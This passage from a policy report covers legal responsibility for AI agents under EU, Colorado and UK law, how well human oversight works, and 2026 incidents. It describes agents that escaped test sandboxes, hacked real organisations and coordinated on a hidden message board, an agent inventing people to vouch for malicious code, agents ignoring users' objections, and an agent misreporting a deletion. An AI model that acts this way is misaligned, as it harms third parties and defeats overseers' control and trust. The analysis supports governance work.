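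An employer often won't know how much computation the developer used. If it can't estimate this either, the Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. The employer's retraining would use about 0.1% of the lower threshold. Even companies above the threshold generally owe the model duties only for what they changed, such as documenting the data they added.

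This rule is easy to apply, and it sensibly spares thousands of small companies from duties they couldn't meet. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to danger. A modifier may be able to remove a model's safeguards with a few hundred examples, using computation far below the threshold. Under the test that CMS describes, this could be a significant change in systemic risk. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could presumably still treat such a modifier as a provider, but the modifier might reasonably think it had no provider duties.

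Whatever the result of this calculation, the employer may still have provider duties, because the threshold applies only to the model. A company that does no training can still become the provider of a high-risk system by using an existing agent for a new purpose.

### An agent that screens job applicants

An employer may become the provider of a high-risk AI system without changing any software. This could happen, for example, if it buys a general-purpose agent that reads files, writes emails and fills in forms, and a recruiter gives the agent 300 applications and asks for the best ten.

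Some people have questioned whether the Act covers agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says an agent must be able to take in information from its environment and act on it. Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act* quotes the Commission's conclusion that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". But Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*).

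The dispute matters little here because the definition expressly includes systems that generate recommendations or decisions, and a shortlist is a recommendation. It could matter more for an agent that only carries out actions, such as deleting old applications.

Screening applicants is also clearly high-risk. The Act exempts some minor tasks within the listed uses, but never a system that profiles people, and an agent profiles candidates when it evaluates them from their personal data. Splitting the work among several agents, so that one reads the applications, another scores them and a third writes the rejections, wouldn't change the classification. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat such agents as high-risk when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

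Who counts as the provider depends mainly on the purpose for which the vendor sold the agent. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents.

| Vendor's position on hiring | Likely provider | What the vendor owes | What the employer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows it | Vendor | All provider duties | Deployer duties |
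| Says nothing | Probably the employer, but disputable | At least help and information | Probably provider and deployer duties |
| Clearly forbids it | Employer | No duty to help under Article 25(2) | Provider and deployer duties |

A vendor that advertises the agent for recruitment is the provider from the start, and the employer is an ordinary deployer. This is best for the applicants because the vendor knows the agent and can test it once for all its customers. The employer can still become the provider later, for example by making a substantial modification.

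If the vendor clearly forbids the use and the employer goes ahead anyway, the employer changes the agent's intended purpose and becomes its provider. It then has to document how the agent works, assess its conformity, register it and add a CE mark. Article 25(2) doesn't require the vendor to help, and most employers couldn't do this without the vendor's help. The ban therefore stops honest employers from using the agent this way, but when a careless employer ignores it, the duties fall on the company least able to meet them.

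The employer might still be able to demand help under the rule on suppliers. That rule requires a written agreement with whoever supplies an AI system for use in a high-risk one, and it has no exception for suppliers that forbade the use. But making the vendor support a use it had prohibited would be odd, and a court might well refuse to do so.

A ban is also less convincing if the vendor's other statements contradict it. Suppose the terms forbid hiring decisions, but an advertisement shows a manager asking the agent to "find the best candidate". Sales materials help define the intended purpose, so an authority could reasonably decide that the vendor intended the agent for hiring.

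The difficult case is a vendor that doesn't mention hiring. One could argue that an agent sold for "any office task" is also sold for hiring, since sorting job applications is an office task. On this reading, the recruiter hasn't changed the agent's purpose, so the vendor is the provider and couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by being vague.

The opposing argument is stronger because the third act listed in Article 25 expressly includes general-purpose systems, and it would hardly ever apply to them if "general" already meant every possible use. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* likewise explains that a deployer can become the provider when it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The employer is therefore probably the provider, but the vendor has to help because it never clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This leaves the employer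 in a much better position than if the vendor had forbidden the use.

*Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, notes that providers are responsible for classifying their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons thinks this raises the stakes for providers because their decisions can affect other companies along the chain. As with Boeing's classification of MCAS, the party that proposes the category benefits from a lower one.

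The final guidelines may settle some of these questions. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the final version is planned for the end of the year. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Act Update* that the guidelines aren't strictly binding but will influence regulators.

The identity of the provider may also determine who supervises it. If one company made both the model and the agent, the AI Office supervises it as the provider, while national authorities supervise customers that only deploy the agent. If an employer becomes the provider of an agent built on someone else's model, a national authority probably supervises it as a provider too. The AI Office would then supervise a model developer with thousands of customers for the uses the developer allows, while authorities in up to 27 countries would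 supervise the customers that ignore the developer's ban on other uses.

The simplest solution for the employer is to ask the vendor, before buying, to confirm in writing that the agent is intended for screening applicants. If the vendor refuses, the employer should buy another tool and tell its recruiters not to use this one for applications. Otherwise, the employer could take on a provider's duties if even one recruiter uses the agent to screen applicants.

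### Colorado's narrower law

A 2024 Colorado law divided duties more evenly between developers and deployers. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk systems, including those that played a substantial part in hiring. Developers had to give deployers the information they needed to assess a system. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, carry out impact assessments and notify the people affected. A company that intentionally and substantially modified a system also counted as a developer, so duties could pass to it, as they can in the EU.

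The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Its start date moved from February to June 2026, and in May the governor signed a replacement. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that make consequential decisions or are a substantial factor in them | Those that process personal data and "materially influence" such decisions |
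| Developer | Take reasonable care; give information to deployers | Give documentation to deployers |
| Deployer | Take reasonable care; manage risks; assess impacts; notify people | Notify people; explain adverse decisions; offer human review |

Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that Colorado's AI law no longer imposes a duty of care on developers or deployers. The duty to pass on information remains, whereas California's comparable privacy regulations on automated decisions place no such duty on developers (DLA Piper, 2026).

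Under Colorado's new law, an employer whose agent contributes to a rejection must explain the decision and the agent's role to the applicant within 30 days. The employer must also tell the applicant how to get more information, including the system's name, version and developer, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

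These rights could help an applicant whose application the agent misread, but they are much less useful for finding discrimination. If the agent rejects 90% of women and 80% of men, a rejected woman can't tell from her own rejection letter that anything is wrong. Somebody has to compare hundreds of decisions, and under the 2024 law the deployer's impact assessment would have been the natural place to do it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the AI law no longer requires anyone to look for the pattern in advance.

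Several pressures led to the change. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the original law with reservations and that attempts to amend it failed in 2025. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites concerns about overregulation, the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws, and the EU's own delay. A bipartisan committee then recommended the new approach. A federal lawsuit also challenged the 2024 law, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the attorney general promised not to enforce it while the replacement was pending.

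None of this is evidence that the original division of duties would have failed, because nobody ever had to comply with it. Companies had argued that it would cost too much, and they may have been right, but the state replaced it before anyone could find out.

Colorado's new law also treats a vendor's ban on using its agent for hiring much as the EU does. The table in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that the law limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. An employer that ignores the ban would bear most of the responsibility in either place. In the EU it would have to assess the agent before using it, whereas in Colorado it could start using the agent at once and explain the rejections afterwards.

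## Operators, maintainers and users after release

Somebody has to notice when a running agent goes wrong, however the law divides the duties. After release, this job falls mainly to the operator, the maintainer and the user, who may have had no part in building the agent.

### Watching, repairing and reporting

The operator watches the running system and intervenes. In the shop, the support team should know how many refunds the agent makes on a normal day and look into any sudden change. It also needs a way to limit losses when nobody is watching. If a fault made the agent send $50 every minute from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m., the shop would lose $45,000 overnight. An automatic limit of ten refunds an hour would reduce the loss to $7,500.

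Users who notice a problem can't always stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures of AI agents. In 60 of them, users saw that something was wrong but had no time to prevent the immediate consequence. In 42, an attempt to intervene or take over failed, most often because the agent carried on after the user objected. The shop therefore needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, such as cancelling its access at the payment company.

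The maintainer repairs faults and retests the system after every change, including its own repairs. For example, an instruction that stops a shop's AI agent from issuing duplicate refunds might also block the second refund for a customer who returned two kettles. When the shop retires the agent, the maintainer should cancel its passwords and delete its memory, because an unmonitored agent shouldn't be able to send money.

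Users report faults and are often the first to know about them. But they have little reason to report mistakes in their favour. Someone refunded $80 instead of $50 may well keep quiet, so the support team should also check a sample of the refunds that nobody complained about.

### When the vendor changes the model

Model developers often offer both a fixed version of a model and a general name that always points to the newest version. An agent builder that uses the general name can get a different model without changing its own software.

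*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun adding formatting marks around its code, so the code may have been just as good. An agent that passed those answers straight to a computer would still have failed, and the model's developer might have seen nothing wrong in its own tests.

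The developer can also miss a fault in the model itself. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later said that its usual tests had looked good and that none of its release tests measured flattery. A refund agent built on such a model might approve more refunds because customers wanted them.

Using a fixed version postpones the problem until the developer retires it. Suppose the developer gives 60 days' notice. The work could go as follows:

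1. The developer tests the replacement and tells builders which of its earlier guarantees still hold.
2. The builder runs both models on the same saved requests, with the payment tool disconnected, and compares the answers one by one.
3. The shop repeats its own trial on old refund requests.
4. The builder moves a small share of live requests to the new model while the shop's staff watch.
5. The builder moves the rest, early enough to switch back before the old model disappears.

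The second step needs to compare individual errors as well as totals. If each model gets 10 of 1,000 requests wrong but they share only two of those errors, the new model makes eight mistakes that are new to the shop's staff, who may have learned to watch for the old ones.

The builder must be responsible for retesting the agent. The shop's contract should say so and require the builder to pass on the developer's notice. If the builder has gone out of business, the shop probably has to go back to handling refunds by hand. More generally, Jenkins and colleagues left open at which points the duties to monitor, intervene and compensate should pass from one company to another.

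### An incident report under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some reporting compulsory, but only for high-risk systems, so the hiring agent is again the better example. Suppose an employer discovers that its agent has rejected every applicant who mentioned a pregnancy. The Act counts a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights as a "serious incident". The report should then travel like this:

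1. Under Article 26(5), the employer immediately informs the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority.
2. Under Article 72, the vendor must already be collecting and analysing data on how the agent performs for its customers, so it can check whether other employers have the same problem.
3. Under Article 73, the vendor reports to the authority of the country where the incident happened. It must do this as soon as it finds a causal link between the agent and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one.
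4. The vendor investigates, and the authority decides what to do.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* gives the general time limit in step 3, and The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* adds two shorter ones.

| Incident | Latest date for the vendor's report |
|---|---|
| Breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware |
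| Death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The first report may be incomplete, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Within seven days of receiving the report, the authority can order measures such as a recall.

This chain is most likely to fail before anyone sends a message, because the employer can't report a pattern it hasn't noticed. As in Colorado, a single rejected applicant can't see the pattern, and a recruiter who sees only the agent's shortlist may never look for it.

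The next weak point is communication between employer and vendor. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 starts the 15-day period when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so an employer that waits a month to tell the vendor delays the rest of the process by a month. If the vendor doesn't answer within 24 hours, the employer takes on the vendor's duties under the draft. A silent vendor therefore can't block the report, but the employer would have to investigate an agent whose internal workings it can't inspect. An employer that has itself become the provider has no vendor to tell, so nobody who knows the agent better examines the problem.

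The vendor also has an incentive to doubt that its agent caused the harm, because a report can lead to a recall. Without the model developer's records, it may be unable to tell whether the agent was responsible. Article 73 requires the provider of the high-risk system to report, not the supplier of the model inside it.

Finally, repairing the agent may destroy the evidence. Under the draft guidance, the vendor must inform the authorities before changing the system in ways that could affect the investigation. But the model developer might update the model that week without knowing about the incident. A vendor can avoid this by using a fixed version of the model.

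Employers don't have to start this chain until the rules for hiring begin to apply in December 2027.

### How closely people check an agent

Many companies and lawmakers rely on a person to catch problems that testing missed. Recent measurements suggest that people are much worse at this than companies and lawmakers assume.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and asks permission before it acts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

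Testers refused only six commands that the checker missed. Together, the person and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point better than the checker alone. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might be more alert, but the experiment didn't test that. Anthropic was also defending a change to its product, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Even so, the testers' catch rate of 13.6% is so low that real developers could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

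Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. This is weaker evidence, because most requests are probably harmless.

People without a software background did better in a different experiment, though still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated agent that handled email, purchases and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these. An automatic reviewer let through about 46%, so it had no advantage when the task was to judge what the user wanted rather than to spot plainly dangerous commands.

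A third group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance and let through 60%. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they usually said yes. A shop that sets most of its refund policy to "ask an employee" postpones the decision in the same way.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes. They handed in faulty work in 43 of the 71 tasks with a hidden mistake, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who found the mistake had spent nearly twice as long on the task. A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a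 visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These last numbers are too small to rely on.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in real software projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, while their comments per review fell by 22% between their first reviews and their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust.

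Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The approval request may also give users little help in judging an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of damaged files, and weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

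Better interfaces may not be enough for users to oversee agents reliably. The new interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers down until they approve anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that designers build coding agents to look for another route when a user denies permission, so a refusal may not stop them.

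Human supervision still has some use. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests, so people do push back when a decision seems worth making. Wu and colleagues also cite usage records in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but interrupted the agent more often too.

The shop should therefore send its employees the ten strangest refunds of the day rather than all 200. It should also measure how well they check, because otherwise it is only assuming that an employee will notice a wrong refund. A manager could slip one plainly wrong refund into the queue each week, with the payment disabled. If the staff catch 40 of 50 in a year, the shop can put a catch rate of about 80% in its safety case.

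### The moral crumple zone

A company that relies on an inattentive person to supervise an automated system can still blame that person when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the supervisor's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

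One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Much of the public discussion was about their mistakes, but automation had done most of the flying for years, so they had little practice at taking over in such conditions. They then had to take over when flying the aircraft was especially difficult.

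A person can be in a moral crumple zone and still have done something wrong. The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows this clearly. Ryan and colleagues used it to map responsibilities, and the details come from the investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software didn't determine that a crash was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then it delayed hard braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The car sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

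The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures to stop them from trusting the automation too much. Uber could review recordings of its drivers but rarely did. Some months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. If one person looks away a third of the time, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody is watching when an emergency begins. With two people who each look away that often, independently of each other,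 the chance is one in nine, although each might pay less attention because the other is there. The NTSB also cited two further factors: Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, but no one else at Uber was charged. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

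Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's idea perfectly, because she could have braked and chose to look at her phone. But Uber had good reason to expect that some drivers would stop watching, and it alone controlled the delay, the crew size and the checks on drivers. Prosecuting only the driver gave other companies little reason to change any of these.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more of this responsibility on companies. A car can count as self-driving only if the government authorises it, and each authorised car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives itself. This "authorised self-driving entity" will probably be the manufacturer or software developer. Regulators can fine the company, require it to fix problems, or suspend the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds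 information they need.

The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, such as for speeding or running a red light. Some duties remain with the person:

- staying fit to drive and ready to take over when the car asks
- having insurance and keeping the car roadworthy
- making sure that children wear seat belts
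- parking legally

If the car asks the user to take over, it must give them enough time to do so. The user's immunity from prosecution ends when that time runs out, so a user who ignores the request can be prosecuted for what follows. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, which stops a company from handing over control a moment before a crash and blaming the user.

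Some journeys, such as those in a driverless taxi, will have nobody ready to drive. A licensed operator is then responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Passengers have no driving duties.

This division is much better than the one in Tempe, because people can answer a clear request, which is easier than watching a road for hours while nothing happens. In the shop, an employee would be responsible for the refunds the agent passes to them, and the builder for those it makes alone. The difficult part is deciding how much warning to give, since ten seconds might be enough for someone reading a newspaper but not for someone who has fallen asleep.

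Most of this isn't in force yet. The Act became law in May 2024, but the main scheme needs detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government announced that pilots of driverless taxi- and bus-like services could start in spring 2026, with the full Act to follow in the second half of 2027. The new immunity would not apply before then.

### Agents of Chaos

The British scheme works only because everyone can identify the authorised company, the operator and the user. An experiment with AI agents suggests what happens when even the agent can't reliably tell whose orders to follow.

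In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had memory, files, an email account and access to a group chat. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Each had an "owner" who configured it and controlled its permissions. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

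The paper describes eleven successful attacks. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. Another gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. The study also includes attacks that failed, such as a request to fake an email. Because the study aimed to find weaknesses, it doesn't estimate how often they occur. A company that restricted its agents more would probably avoid some of them.

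In the case that best shows the problem of responsibility, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner told it a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it suggested resetting the whole account. She agreed, and confirmed when it asked again. The reset wiped the agent's email setup, which the owner then had to reinstall. The agent reported that the message was deleted, but it was still in the mailbox on the email company's website.

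The agent had asked for approval before a drastic action, as good practice requires, but it had asked the wrong person.

Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for blame: the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the platform, and the company that trained the model. They don't choose among them, because the answer differs between psychology, philosophy and law. They also think current agents lack the foundations for accountability. An agent receives instructions and ordinary text in the same form, can't reliably verify who is speaking, and tends to satisfy whoever spoke most recently or insistently. Shapira and colleagues therefore leave open whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the person who made the request or the organisation that deployed the agent.

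The difficulty comes partly from asking one broad question, so Thompson's advice to describe a failure narrowly helps. If the platform had a setting that let only the owner order a reset, the owner should have used it. If it had no such setting, its developers should have provided one or warned owners that it was missing. The researcher is responsible for requesting the reset, and the model company is responsible for whatever it knew about how easily people could persuade its model to take such actions. These answers may all be right at once, but they depend on facts that someone must have recorded.

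### What the logs would have to record

A transcript of the conversation isn't enough. To settle the case of the deleted email, investigators would need the records in this table.

| Question | Record | Who can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the order? | A verified identity, since anyone can copy a display name | Messaging service and agent builder |
| Did that person have the authority? | The permissions in force at that moment | Owner or deployer |
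| What led the agent to act? | Model version, instructions and memory, with the author of every change | Model developer and agent builder |
| What did the person who approved it see? | Exact wording of the request, time on screen, and answer | Agent builder |
| What actually happened? | The outside service's own record | Email company |
| Who knew about the risk? | Warnings, test results and fault reports, with dates | Every party |

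The agent must not be able to change these records. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' experiment could edit their own instructions and memory, so a copy of the records on the agent's machine would have been weak evidence.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to turn such records into shares of responsibility. They measure a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability of the harm if that party's relevant decisions had been different or absent. They count the contribution only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They assign any remaining responsibility to institutions that could have closed the gap, such as those that set standards.

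Suppose investigators replay the conversation 100 times and the agent wipes the email setup in 80. If a rule lets only the owner order a reset, the agent wipes it in 5, so the missing rule contributes 0.75. If the agent instead has a tool for deleting single emails, it wipes the setup in 10, so the missing tool contributes 0.70. The contributions add up to more than 1 because either measure would have prevented most of the harm. Hu and colleagues would scale them down to shares.

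The method works poorly for pairs of failures such as the developer's missing warning and the shop's unread documentation, because correcting only one of them does not change the outcome. It therefore assigns zero contribution to both failures and all the responsibility to institutions. Investigators should also test what happens when they correct both failures together.

Replays also need the original model. If the developer has retired it, investigators can only guess what would have happened, which is a good reason to keep old versions available for investigations.

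Even complete logs show only what each party did and knew, so they can't settle who should have set the access rule unless a contract, standard or law assigned that duty beforehand.

Detailed logs also threaten people's privacy. A complete log of the email leak in *Agents of Chaos* would include the Social Security number, so anyone who could read the log could leak it again. Jenkins and colleagues recommend keeping routine data separate from the evidence needed to investigate incidents, and giving each party access only to what it needs.

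## Who had to check the test environments in the incidents of 2026

An AI agent can harm outsiders before its release. In 2026, agents from several leading developers broke into the systems of real organisations while the developers, or evaluators working with them, were testing the agents' hacking ability.

In such a test, the tester builds a simulated company network, gives the agent tools and starts it, and so acts as both integrator and operator. There is no deployer, and the people at risk don't know about the test. Developers also switch off some of the model's safeguards to see what it can do without them. Safety then depends largely on the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent out of other people's systems, and on someone checking that the isolation works.

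### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, built the sandbox and run the tests, so it had no contractor to blame. Its staff had also noticed trouble well before the break-in. OpenAI gave these dates in its technical report on the incident:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and found that agents had reached the internet without permission.
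- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. They took it offline.
- On 7 July, after some repairs, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

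OpenAI adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. One company owned the whole environment, but duties within a company also need to be assigned to specific people. The staff on call had to decide for themselves whether the agents' behaviour was a reason to stop. A standing rule to stop any test in which agents use systems without permission would have spared them that decision. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

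OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

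But OpenAI chose the period for them to examine, 7 to 13 July, which began ten days after the decision to let the test continue. Public information about that decision therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although the company also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings.

### Anthropic, its contractor and three other customers

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A contractor, Irregular, had built and run the test environments. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did.

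Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew the connection was open. Either could have checked it before the tests, watched them live or read the records more thoroughly. Anthropic decided to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

In mid-August, Irregular said in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available", and it didn't blame its customers. It concentrated on one scenario, in which its engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real web address. Their background check missed the match, which Irregular put down to "human oversight".

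Irregular and Anthropic agree on the main cause, but Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three, one for each organisation. One engineer's slip could explain a fault in one scenario, but if all three had the same fault, probably nobody was routinely checking the connection. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate.

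Neither company says which of them was supposed to confirm that the environment was closed. Irregular argues that some hacking tests need internet access to be realistic. If so, an engineer who notices an open connection can't tell whether it is a mistake unless somebody has written down the intended setting.

Under Thompson's rule, ignorance is an excuse only if it isn't negligent, which is a problem for both companies. Trying to open a public website from inside the environment would probably have revealed the fault in minutes. Finding it afterwards was much harder. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six bad ones. Someone who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

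Irregular was also testing models for Anthropic's competitors. On 29 July it told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a test, according to OpenAI (2026). EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar break-in, which an Irregular spokesperson attributed to the same problem. Google's Gemini had got into the systems of three companies in May. Google says Gemini stopped each time after identifying the companies as real.

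Four of the world's richest AI developers were relying on the same contractor's sandbox. If any of them had tested the connection before accepting the environment, that test might have protected the other three. This is a strong argument for second-party checks, even when the contractor is a specialist.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had changed its mind, and its researchers concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. This puts more of the responsibility on Anthropic, because Irregular could close the sandbox but only Anthropic could train the models to stop. Both could have monitored the runs, which took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work each, long enough for someone to intervene.

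### A public evaluator with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July. It deliberately gave agents internet access during a hacking test so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Someone therefore had to decide whether leaving the sandbox open to the internet was still safe, rather than confirm that it was closed.

AISI acknowledges in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A project maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

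AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found the problem through general monitoring because it had no monitoring designed for the test.

The models' developers shared this responsibility. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Both were running without their usual filters against hacking, which AISI could switch off because the developers trusted it as a tester. But OpenAI heard about the incident only on 3 August, six days after AISI discovered it. A developer that agrees to remove its safeguards could reasonably ask for a call the same day, since other evaluators may be running the same model with the same settings.

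AISI's financial independence from developers did not make its test environment safer. AISI, a public evaluator, now plans to have an outside evaluator, METR, review the incident.

### How the victims found out

The delay before victims heard about a break-in varied from days to months.

| Incident | When it happened | When the tester or developer found out | When the victims heard |
|---|---|---|---|
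| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI explained on 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 24 July | Two on 27 July, the third later |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | By September |
| Google's tests with Irregular | May | Late July at the latest | By 18 September |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, the platform involved, by 4 August |

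Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI took another three days to discover that its agents were the likely attackers.

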